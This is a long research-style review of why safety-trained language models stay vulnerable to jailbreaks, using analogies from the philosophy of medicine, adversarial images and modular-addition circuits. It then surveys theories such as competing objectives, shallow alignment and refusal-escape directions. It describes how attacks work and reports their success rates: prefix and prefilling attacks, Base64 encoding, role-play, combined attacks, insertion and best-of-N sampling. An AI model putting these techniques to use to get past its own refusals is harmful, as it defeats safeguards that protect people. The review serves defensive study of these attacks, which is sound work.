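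Even when many causes share a common pathway, the last cause in the chain isn't always the most useful one. In *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine*, Ross and Kendler object to the assumption that causes closer to a disease explain it better or are easier to control. Restrictions on marketing and selling alcohol reduce alcoholism more than treating individuals does, even though they act much further from the illness. When a gene causes a disease through a damaged protein, people still usually cite the gene. So even if every jailbreak ends by suppressing refusal, the best explanation of why models are vulnerable might lie earlier, in how they represent requests or how developers train them.

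### What germ theory got right

Germ theory is the most famous success of the idea that each disease has one cause. Before the late nineteenth century, doctors gave most diseases long lists of causes. They blamed cholera on alcohol, lack of exercise, bad air, mental exhaustion and lack of religious belief, in combinations that varied from patient to patient. Ross (2018) points out in *The Doctrine of Specific Etiology* that this scheme could fit any pattern of illness and did very little to help prevent it. Explaining jailbreaks by a compliant region has much the same fault if researchers redraw the region after every new jailbreak.

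Robert Koch's work on anthrax set a higher standard for proving what causes a disease. Sick livestock often had rod-shaped particles in their blood, but nobody knew whether these caused the disease or were a by-product of it. Koch injected pure cultures of the bacterium into animals and showed that the disease always followed, and that it never occurred without the bacterium. Researchers soon identified the bacteria that cause tuberculosis, diphtheria and cholera. Koch couldn't find an animal that caught cholera, so he had to rely on natural experiments for that disease.

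The philosopher Alex Broadbent criticises the one-cause model that came out of this work. Modern epidemiologists mainly study chronic diseases that don't spread from person to person, and these often have no single cause. But he thinks saying that diseases have many causes isn't enough, since this merely rejects the old model. He instead proposes explaining a disease by what distinguishes people who have it from a comparison group who don't. Patching studies of jailbreaks do something similar when they compare a successful attack with a refused version of the same request.

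Ross agrees that many diseases have several causes, but thinks that critics have misunderstood why germ theory succeeded. Medicine already had a theory of many causes, and it worked badly. Germ theory improved on it by counting something as a cause only if it gave control over the disease, a standard that makes just as much sense when control depends on two factors. This seems right, and it counts against some pluralist accounts of jailbreaks as well as some unified ones. A list of ten features that successful prompts tend to have is no better than the old list of causes for cholera unless changing those features changes what the model does.

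Germ theory also survived an objection similar to one against single explanations of jailbreaks. Some critics doubted that the anthrax bacterium caused the disease, because cattle could eat its spores and stay healthy. Ross replies that a cause need not work everywhere in the body, as long as it works somewhere. Someone who believes in a single cause of jailbreaks can say the same about failed attacks, but should name the conditions under which the cause works before running the test, because otherwise any failure can be explained away.

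### When to split a category

Neuroscientists have a well-known argument for splitting. A patient known as H. M. had surgery for severe epilepsy that removed the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could learn new skills but couldn't retain new facts or events. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, sets out the reasoning that researchers built on cases like this:

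1. Memory for facts and memory for skills can fail independently.
2. If two things can fail independently, they have distinct mechanisms.
3. If a supposed single kind has two distinct mechanisms, it is really two kinds.
4. So memory for facts and memory for skills are two kinds of memory.

Craver calls the third step "No Dissociable Realization", and argues that it can't hold in general, because a mouse contains countless independent mechanisms but nobody concludes that it is many kinds of animal. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran had used a similar principle to argue that the self is an illusion. One of his examples was a patient, DF, who couldn't recognise the shapes of objects but could post a letter through a slot without error. Craver replies that the self, as people usually think of it, is an entity with many capacities, like a mouse. He would restrict the principle to activities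 and properties, such as remembering a fact.

Separate mechanisms aren't always enough to justify splitting one kind into two. Each kidney can fail without the other, but both filter blood in the same way, so there is only one kind of filtering. Craver thinks the two mechanisms must also operate in different circumstances or have come about differently. Fact memory and skill memory pass this test, since people acquire them differently and use them for different things.

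Complying with a harmful request is an activity, so the restricted principle could apply to it. The strongest evidence of separate mechanisms would be one intervention that stopped cipher attacks but not role-play attacks, and another that did the reverse. But if the two interventions only disabled duplicate components in different layers, the case would be more like the kidneys.

The second step of the argument is also shaky for neural networks. Craver mentions David Plaut, who argued, using evidence from artificial networks, that damage can disrupt two categories of memory independently even when they share a single network. Two attack families that respond to different interventions might therefore still share one network of components, and researchers would have to look at what the interventions changed before counting two mechanisms.

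### Partly a matter of convention

In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) argued that human convention partly determines when two mechanisms are of the same type and where one mechanism ends and another begins. A blog post about the paper, *In Response to Craver* (2016), quotes his remark that people may "lump or split the same putative kind in different ways", depending on which mechanism they consult. If he is right, more data about jailbreaks won't by itself settle how many mechanisms there are.

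De Canson accepts much of this but denies that every grouping is legitimate. Her example is multiple sclerosis, in which immune cells damage the insulation around nerve fibres. In the relapsing-remitting form, the body repairs some of the damage and symptoms partly subside, whereas in the primary-progressive form this repair never happens. A broad description of the mechanism covers both forms and a detailed one separates them, and de Canson points out that doctors use whichever suits their purpose. But no mechanism is shared by only multiple sclerosis and cardiovascular disease, so no purpose could justify classing those two as a single disease.

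Glennan (2025), in *On Mechanisms, Pathways, and their Models*, gives another reason why counts of mechanisms can differ. He sorts mechanisms along five largely independent dimensions: the phenomenon, the parts, their activities, how these are organised, and how the mechanism came to exist. Two mechanisms may match on only some of these. For example, a role-play attack and a cipher attack might use different attention components that are organised in similar ways and exist because of the same gap in safety training. Whether that counts as one mechanism depends on which dimensions matter to the person asking.

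There is a practical way to make the question answerable. Causes count as shared, for a given purpose, if what researchers learn from some cases lets them control or predict others. Suppose role-play attacks and cipher attacks each succeed 60% of the time. Using only role-play attacks, a researcher finds a change to the hidden states that cuts their success rate to 10%. The transfer to cipher attacks is then

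transfer = (fall in the cipher success rate) / (fall in the role-play success rate)

If the same change cuts cipher attacks to 15%, the transfer is 45/50, or 0.9, and the two families share a cause for the purpose of blocking attacks. If it cuts them only to 55%, the transfer is 0.1, and they do not share a cause for that purpose. The model must also keep answering harmless requests. The answer may be different for monitoring, where it would be enough for a probe trained on role-play attacks to detect cipher attacks very well, as it might even if no single intervention stopped both.

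This test is close to an idea in Ross (2020), *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, which judges causes partly by how many cases they control. Cigarette smoke may contain several chemicals that can each cause lung cancer. Removing one chemical would prevent some smoking-related cancers, but stopping smoking would prevent nearly all of them, whichever chemical was responsible. Ross was answering the philosopher Elliott Sober, who held that lower-level detail never makes an explanation worse, although it may explain more than people want to know. Ross replies that naming one chemical explains too little about lung cancer across a population, though the particular chemical may be what matters when explaining a single patient's cancer.

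Some of the disagreement about jailbreaks comes from the same difference in what people are trying to explain. Kumar and Ahuja are looking for the cause of one particular success, whereas a refusal score that controlled nearly all successes would explain the population as a whole.

### Adversarial images

For over a decade, neural network researchers have proposed and argued over single explanations meant to cover all or most adversarial images. These are pictures with changes too small for people to notice that make a network misclassify them, and they were forerunners of the optimised-text attacks on language models.

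In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, the tendency of networks to behave like simple weighted sums. If a network's score for a label is the sum of each input number *x* times a weight *w*, an attacker can shift every input by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score. The total change is

change in score = ε × (sum of the sizes of all the weights)

A small colour image contains about 150,000 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the attacker changes each number by 0.01, the tiny effects add up to raise the score by 15, although no part of the picture changes visibly.

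Andrew Ilyas and colleagues explained this differently in 2019, arguing that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that small changes to the image can reverse. In one experiment, they altered images so that a network misclassified them, relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on the result. The new network did surprisingly well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the alterations must have contained useful information about the labels, even though they looked like noise to people.

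Preetum Nakkiran replied by constructing adversarial images without this property. These images fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such images exist, but said their argument required only that some adversarial images exploit real features. A good explanation of many cases did not cover every case an attacker could construct. This precedent is a problem for the claim that all successful jailbreaks share a mechanism, since researchers could also design jailbreaks to avoid that mechanism.

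The next candidate was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis argued that an attacker can affect one feature by slightly changing many others that overlap with it. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1. Increasing each by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The altered features may be unrelated in meaning to the target, which would explain why adversarial changes look like noise. They applied the idea to six known facts about adversarial images, including this one, but concluded only that superposition is "at least one causal factor".

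According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), correlations in the data affect how a network arranges its features. The arrangement determines which features interfere with each other, and the interference determines which attacks work and whether they transfer to other networks. The paper presents superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and as an addition to earlier explanations.

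By August 2026, research had begun to connect two of the rival explanations. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly, was already known to reduce superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes this to the training making networks abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. On an artificial dataset whose features were labelled robust or non-robust in advance, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. The paper still describes the origins of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

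This history gives some support to both sides. Single explanations keep turning out to be incomplete, but the list of causes has not simply grown, because researchers have found that some are parts of the same process. Someone counting causes in 2019 would probably have listed non-robust features and overlapping representations separately, if anyone had proposed the latter by then.

### Modular addition

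A second case from neural networks concerns a much simpler task, modular addition, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 when the limit is 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small network learned to place numbers round a circle and add their angles. On the clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30, the position of 1.

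Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks also put numbers on a circle but then appeared to use a different method, taking the midpoint between the two inputs and determining which slice of the circle it was in. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies on a line at 15 degrees to the starting position, and doubling that angle gives 30 degrees again. *The Clock and the Pizza* calls the earlier method Clock and this one Pizza.

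The methods make different predictions. If two inputs are opposite each other on the circle, such as 1 and 7, their midpoint is at the centre and the Pizza method can't tell which slice it belongs to. More generally, the Clock method gives a possible answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *a* and *b* are the inputs and *w* determines how the numbers are spaced round the circle. The Pizza method multiplies this by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, so its confidence depends on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on addition with a limit of 59. In a network whose attention couldn't adjust to the input, they isolated single circles and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, against about 75% for the Clock formula. A network with ordinary attention fitted the Clock method much better. Other networks used more complicated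 methods, or several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel.

That looked like a clear case of one task with several mechanisms. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues had earlier proposed a single algorithm for a class of problems that includes both modular addition and reordering lists, but other researchers then reverse-engineered networks trained on list reordering and found that they worked differently.

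*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more abstract description that covers Clock, Pizza and the list networks. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to an evenly spaced set, and only one number is in both sets.

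According to McCracken and colleagues, networks do an approximate version of this. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together when the numbers are arranged around a circle in a particular order. The group includes the right answer and some wrong ones, but different neurons use different arrangements, so the right answer gets the most support overall. The theory predicts that a network needs only about log *n* arrangements for a limit of *n*, so each tenfold increase in the limit should add roughly the same number. The researchers found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, over a very wide range of limits.

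This prediction makes the unification worth having. By Kitcher's standard of stringency, if a description fitted any network, fitting both of these networks would not count in its favour. McCracken and colleagues could have found that the number of arrangements grew in proportion to the limit, and in one simple type of network it does. They can produce the change from one pattern to the other by adding layers or letting the network learn its own representation of the inputs, but they don't know why it happens. They also haven't tested the many related problems between modular addition and list reordering.

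Their description also allowed Clock and Pizza to be different circuits. They compare it to a search procedure that two programmers implement with different data structures. In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They analysed hundreds of circuits, treating all the neurons that contribute to a representation as a group, and concluded that both kinds of network use equivalent representations and the same algorithm. The earlier researchers saw two mechanisms partly because of what they chose to compare.

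Similarly, jailbreaks that involve different components or different local calculations could still share a mechanism at a more abstract level. But modular addition has advantages that jailbreaks lack. Mathematicians understand it completely, every input has an exact right answer, and researchers can train as many small networks as they like. Even so, it took them about two years to get from two algorithms to one proposed description.

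### Why the histories give no odds

Philosophers discuss scurvy and retinitis pigmentosa because they illustrate particular patterns, and germ theory is famous because it worked. These cases are not a random sample of the phenomena that scientists have tried to explain, so counting them does not show how often shared causes turn up.

The proportion would also depend on when someone measured it. Diseases caused by a single gene with a large effect were the easiest to find, and geneticists think they have already found most of them, so the diseases still under study are more likely to have complicated causes. Jailbreak research may have a similar bias, since developers can train models against attacks they understand while attackers look for others. The count also depends on the level of description, as multiple sclerosis and modular addition both show.

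These cases are more useful for deciding what to test. Where a shared cause held up, researchers could usually use it to do something that a list of separate causes didn't allow, such as produce anthrax in a healthy animal or predict how many arrangements a new network would learn.

### Three meanings of "one mechanism"

An experiment that supports the claim that all jailbreaks share a last step may provide little evidence about whether they also share the earlier steps or a general principle, so each claim needs its own test.

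| Claim about successful jailbreaks | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One last step: different causes all produce compliance through the same late change | The change appears in successes from held-out families, and reversing it by the same amount restores refusal | A success without the change, or one that survives its reversal |
| One whole route: the same sequence of changes leads from prompt to answer | Early interventions, as well as late ones, transfer between families | Families that depend on different early steps |
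| One general principle: the same kind of flaw makes every attack possible | The principle predicts new successes and failures, and repairing the flaw weakens held-out families | Attacks that keep working after the flaw has gone, or failed predictions |

The weaker of the two claims about what happens inside the model is that all successful jailbreaks share a last step. Ciphers could work by hiding harm and role-play by changing the model's persona, as long as both then suppress refusal in the same way. The cell-death hypothesis is the same kind of claim about retinitis pigmentosa. Researchers would have to specify the change beforehand, as with any geometric claim.

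If researchers checked 100 randomly chosen successful attacks and found the same last step in all of them, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such attacks were exceptions. That would be strong evidence for a claim about most jailbreaks but much weaker evidence for a claim about all of them, because attackers don't choose at random and someone could set out to build an exception, as Nakkiran did with images.

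Attacks share a route only if they match from an early stage, in how the model reads the request and whether it recognises the harm, as well as at the end. If cipher attacks depend on a failure of harm recognition and role-play attacks leave it intact, there are at least two routes, even if both finish at the same step. Researchers could test this by restoring harm recognition alone and seeing which attacks stop. Given Plaut's networks, they should also check that a difference between families doesn't just come from damaging shared components in different ways.

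A general principle can be true even if attacks share no route or last step. For example, safety training might cover too narrow a range of situations, and different attacks might exploit that through unrelated parts of the model. The main danger is that such a principle will be too vague. People can say "safety training didn't cover this attack" after any successful attack, much as they could once blame any case of cholera on bad air or weak faith. A principle is worth testing only if it predicts which untried attacks will work, or which change in training will stop them.

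## General theories of why safety training fails

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several theories of why safety-trained models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks in general, or at least to a large class of them. Some of these theories describe a process inside the model, while others describe only a condition that many processes could meet.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

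The best-known theory, from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), is that safety training fails because of competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these objectives compete when a prompt sets them against each other. Mismatched generalisation occurs because general training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form it was never taught to refuse.

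Prefix attacks, which instruct the model to begin its reply with agreement, are the clearest example of competing objectives. The instruction is harmless by itself, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model obeys. Text on the internet rarely moves from enthusiastic agreement to a refusal, so once the model has agreed, the most plausible continuation is an answer. Encoded requests illustrate mismatched generalisation. Large models learn common encodings from general text, but safety training probably contains few harmful requests written that way.

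Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests and labelled the replies by hand. The models and success rates are long out of date, but the design is still instructive because the researchers altered the part of each attack that was supposed to matter. On GPT-4, the prefix attack worked 22% of the time, and replacing the agreement with a neutral greeting cut this to 6%. Rules that forbade the usual language of refusal worked 25% of the time, and reversing the rules cut this to zero. With only 32 requests, though, the drop from 22% to 6% is a drop from seven successes to two.

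A comparison of models showed that a more capable one can be vulnerable to an encoding attack that a weaker one is too limited to understand. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read requests in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as text, and gave unclear replies to 91% of them and harmful replies to 3%. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful replies to 34%. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that making models bigger would not solve either problem.

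Combined attacks did best, with one reaching a 94% success rate on GPT-4. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. It also refused a harmless request inside the same role-play prompts, which suggests it had learned to reject the format. Several other kinds of attack still worked on it.

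Neither cause is a mechanism in the philosophers' sense. An objective is part of how a model is trained, and Wei and colleagues did not identify which parts of the trained model implement it or how one objective overrides another. They had no access to the models' weights and acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

The two categories also overlap. The Base64 attack succeeded 34% of the time when both the request and the reply were encoded, but only 9% when just the request was. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that the opening of a reply influences whether the model refuses, and they explained prefix attacks the same way. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies a harmful request disguised as an educational question as a case of competing objectives, but the disguise might equally work because safety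 training contained few harmful requests of that sort. The taxonomy refines the 2023 theory by considering which domains of language training covers, but still describes the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation with combined attacks. It hypothesises that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination lies further from anything in safety training. The hypothesis has the merit of being falsifiable, but a combination might also succeed by putting more pressure on the model to comply, so its success wouldn't show which of the two causes was responsible.

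The mismatched generalisation explanation makes a firmer prediction about training. If an encoded prompt works only because safety training didn't cover that encoding, then adding examples of refusals to prompts in that encoding should stop the attack.

### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed a more specific fault. They argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the rest much as it was. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

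P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

If training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9, the model will almost never give the harmful answer in ordinary use. But anyone who can get the model past the first token will see the rest of the answer 90% of the time.

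To measure how deep training goes, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they came from. At each position in a reply, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for the next token are:

divergence = sum over tokens of *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the chat model's probability for a token and *q* is the base model's. If there were only two possible tokens, and training moved their probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.01 and 0.99, the divergence would be about 0.64. If training changed nothing, it would be zero. The researchers ran Llama-2 and Gemma models along harmful answers to 330 requests, and the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

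They also gave base models the opening words of a refusal. This cut the Llama base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. A model with no safety training can already continue a refusal, so training can greatly reduce harmful answers just by making the opening more likely. Nothing in ordinary training discourages this shortcut. People rarely write examples in which an assistant begins a harmful answer and then stops, and if a model always opens with a refusal, reinforcement learning hardly ever has a harmful opening to penalise.

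If shallow training causes the weakness, deeper training should reduce it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training examples, the reply began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They tested the resulting model against attacks that used optimised text, unusual sampling settings, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

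| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The results are good evidence that three rather different attacks share a weakness. But on the first set of requests, successes fell by over 90% for prefilling but only by half for optimised text. Either the new training was incomplete or optimised text also works in some other way.

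Shallow alignment might explain a last step that many attacks share, since many could end by changing the opening of the reply. It doesn't explain how they change it. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words directly. With a story or a cipher, something earlier in the model has to make agreement more likely than refusal, and that could differ between attack families.

Later work has tried to explain why training stays shallow. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to a training signal that concentrates on early tokens and fades later. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derived a similar effect mathematically. Supervised fine-tuning raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. A base model might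 give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.1, so 1 − *p* is 0.9. Once the refusal is under way, the next word may already have a probability of 0.99, so 1 − *p* is only 0.01.

Their theorem assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of later tokens. The probabilities they measured rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, which they call a soft version of the assumption. A probability of 0.5 still leaves a push of 0.5, so the argument explains why early tokens change most but doesn't fully explain why later ones would hardly change.

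Lyu and colleagues also showed that models are vulnerable after the opening of a reply. They inserted a short piece of a harmful answer into a refusal already under way and let the model continue. Two chat models returned to the harmful answer more than 75% of the time. Training a model to recover from 50 tokens of harmful opening cut the success rate of prefilling from about 80% to 9.0%, but insertion still worked 22.3% of the time. Training on insertions cut the success rate of insertion to 3.4% and of prefilling to 11.0%. Insertion requires control over the model's partial reply, so it matters more as a test of the theory than as an everyday threat.

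Their explanation is that models tend to continue whatever they have started. The same insertion training cut the success rate of optimised-text attacks from 34.5% to 2.5% and of one kind of rewriting attack from 7.5% to 1.0%, which suggests the weakness is fairly general. For these attacks, though, they compared the result with the original model, not with one given the same amount of ordinary safety training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

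A model can also continue a harmful answer after its hidden states register the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harm recognition becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, when measured at the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. This suggests that the model still represents the harm, and that the connection between recognition and refusal is what is shallow.

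How shallow a model's safety alignment is also depends on its training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged method that suppressed harmful tokens about three times as much as standard preference optimisation, with the difference persisting deep into the reply. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before it commits to answering or refusing. Training changed the model most around that decision, not at the start of the reply. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, so the design may partly move the critical step instead of removing it.

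The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence for shallow alignment applies to selected models and settings but doesn't show that later training affects only style. So even if shallow alignment explains most jailbreaks of Llama-2, a model with different training might fail for other reasons.

### A limit on what safety training can prevent

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, took a more abstract approach. They treated a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

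P(text) = *a* × P<sub>bad</sub>(text) + (1 − *a*) × P<sub>good</sub>(text)

The weight *a* is the share of the bad source before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training makes *a* small. A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis:

odds of bad after the prompt = *a*/(1 − *a*) × P<sub>bad</sub>(prompt)/P<sub>good</sub>(prompt)

A prompt that the bad source would be much more likely to write therefore makes the model behave more like the bad source. Suppose each sentence is *e*<sup>*b*</sup> times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. After *n* sentences, the odds are

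*a*/(1 − *a*) × *e*<sup>*bn*</sup>

If *a* is one in a million and *b* is 0.5, the odds become even when 0.5 × *n* equals the logarithm of 999,999, which is about 13.8. That takes 28 sentences, and another nine or so bring the odds to 99 to 1. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only 14 sentences, because the required length grows with the logarithm of 1/*a*.

Wolf and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any behaviour that meets their conditions, some prompt brings the model's average behaviour as close as one likes to that of the bad source, and they gave a formula for a prompt length that is sufficient. Picking the best-behaved of several replies doesn't remove the problem. With *b* at 0.5, choosing from 100 replies adds about nine sentences to the length in the formula.

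The proof depends on three main assumptions. The bad source must have some weight, so the theorem doesn't apply if training has removed the behaviour completely. The bad source must also stay bad whatever the prompt. Finally, the two sources must remain distinguishable, so that each new sentence from the bad source shifts the odds. If the sources become more alike as the text goes on, the required length can grow much faster. The guarantee covers only the next sentence the model writes, not a long and accurate set of instructions.

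Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so the researchers used a stand-in. They trained a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat to be disagreeable and fed text from the copy to the original. They estimated from how the two models' outputs converged that about three sentences would make the original disagreeable, and it did turn disagreeable after roughly that many. They found a similar pattern with anti-immigration views. Disagreeableness and anti-immigration views are very different from the dangerous requests in most jailbreak studies.

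Based on their experiments, Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that safety training makes the bad source rarer but easier to pick out. Their estimate of *b* was about five times larger for the chat model than for the base model. If training lowered *a* from one in a hundred to one in a million but raised *b* from 0.1 to 0.5, reaching even odds would take 28 sentences instead of 46.

The theorem establishes that a jailbreak is possible, but it doesn't identify the mechanism inside the network that produces it. The proof uses only the probabilities that the model gives to text, so it would work equally well for a lookup table with no layers or hidden states. Stories that bring out a malicious character and the examples in a many-shot attack both fit the theorem's account. But two prompts could shift the probabilities equally while affecting quite different parts of the model.

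The theorem is also hard to test against actual jailbreaks. A shorter attack can succeed without contradicting it, because the formula gives a sufficient length, which may not be the shortest that works. The failure of a long prompt contradicts it only if the prompt was typical of the bad source. Evidence against the theory as an account of real models would have to show that the mixture describes them poorly, for example because text from the bad source stops shifting the odds after a few sentences.

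### Refusal-escape directions

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, May 2026) presents a theory of what happens inside the network. It considers very small changes to the numbers that represent a harmful request at the model's input. Some of these changes make the model more likely to answer without affecting how it interprets the harm in the request. Chen and colleagues call these refusal-escape directions (RED).

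Let *g* be the change to the input that most increases answering over refusing, and let *U* be the set of directions that affect the model's interpretation of the harm. The escape direction is what is left of *g* after removing the part that lies along *U*:

*r* = *g* − (part of *g* along *U*)

In two dimensions, suppose *U* is the horizontal axis. If *g* is (3, 0), then *r* is zero, and small changes can affect refusal only by changing how harmful the request seems. If *g* is (3, 4), then *r* is (0, 4), and an attacker can move the model towards answering without making the request seem less harmful. The vector *r* differs from Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, which lies in the hidden states rather than the input.

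Chen and colleagues prove that *r* is exactly the sum of contributions from different operations in the network. The contributions come from attention, the small networks between attention steps, normalisation (which rescales the hidden state), the connections that add each component's output to the hidden state, and a mismatch at the end of the network. The contribution from this mismatch, called the terminal source, is the part of the model's tendency to answer or refuse that its interpretation of the harm does not account for.

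The decomposition follows from the chain rule, so it holds for any network of this type, however many unrelated weaknesses the network has. Its exactness is therefore not evidence of a shared mechanism, and the loosest geometric accounts of jailbreaks have the same limitation. The decomposition is informative only if the same contribution matters across different attacks.

The second main result is a conditional trade-off between safety and usefulness. The theorem uses very smooth functions. As with polynomials, if two of these functions agree on even a short interval, they agree everywhere. Attention and the small networks would have to match one such function near harmful requests to remove every escape direction there, and another near harmless requests to keep the model useful. If the two functions differ, no setting of the weights can match both exactly.

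Chen and colleagues don't prove that the functions differ in any real model, though they think it likely. They also note that developers may only need to make the escape directions small. Qi and colleagues' further training had already made several attacks much less successful with little loss of helpfulness, so an obstacle to perfect safety needn't rule out large improvements.

The experiments covered five open models and five attack methods, including optimised text and rewriting, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination of model and method. For each jailbreak, the researchers padded the original request with blank tokens to match the jailbreak's length, then moved gradually from the padded request to the jailbreak. The escape direction accounted for nearly all of the local shift towards answering along this path. The terminal source was the contribution that pointed most consistently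 towards answering.

These results are weaker than they look. Chen and colleagues approximated *U* with the single direction in which changes to the original, unpadded request most affected refusal, so the escape direction is zero by definition before padding. Adding blank tokens makes it nonzero, which does show that extra text opens new ways to influence refusal. But the chosen direction has no component in the blank positions, so any change there is automatically at a right angle to it. An attack that mostly adds text will therefore tend to score as using the escape direction.

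Chen and colleagues describe these choices as one controlled way to apply the theory, and leave the main causal tests to future work. Those tests would compare successful jailbreaks with failed attempts and harmless changes to a prompt, and check whether suppressing the terminal source stops attacks. If suppression stopped attacks across several families of jailbreaks, that would be strong evidence that they share a last step. The theory still wouldn't cover every jailbreak, because it assumes that the model continues to interpret the request as harmful, which excludes a cipher that works by hiding the harm from the model.

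### A model of repeated attempts

The most quantitative theory covers a single way of attacking. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker makes many small random changes to a refused request and samples replies until one is harmful. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, borrows a model from physics in which a particle has to cross a barrier to get out of a trap. The chance that one reply is harmful is

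*p* = *e*<sup>−*A* − *h*/*T*</sup>

Here *A* is a fixed barrier for the request, *h* is a second barrier that depends on the random change, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. If *A* is 2, *h* is 3 and *T* is 1, then *p* is *e*<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.7%. If every attempt had the same odds, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 49%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 would affect only the second barrier and increase *p* to 1.8%.

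The barriers vary from request to request. For a given model, five numbers describe the pattern: the average and spread of the fixed barrier, the average and spread of a request's susceptibility to random changes, and the correlation between the two. Biroli fitted these numbers to data with up to 100 random changes per request, then predicted the share of requests that the model would still resist after 10,000. On two models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the closest earlier statistical model.

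Earlier studies had reported that the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded falls as a fixed power of the number of attempts. Biroli tested predictions that could easily have failed and found that the exponent rises from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred. Data from one temperature also predicted success at four others, with errors several times smaller than if both barriers were assumed to depend on temperature.

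The main results used an automated judge that counted many harmless replies as jailbreaks. When people checked the flagged replies blind, they found that only 14% were actually harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The size of the barriers changed with the judge, but the predictions for 10,000 attempts were just as accurate with the stricter one. The mathematical form therefore seems sound, but the original success rates are a poor measure of real harm.

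Evidence from inside the model also gives the theory some support. A probe using only the altered prompt could predict much of the variation in the second barrier, and steering the hidden states changed how often replies were harmful. But a barrier summarizes whatever makes a harmful reply unlikely, so two models with quite different weaknesses could have the same five numbers.

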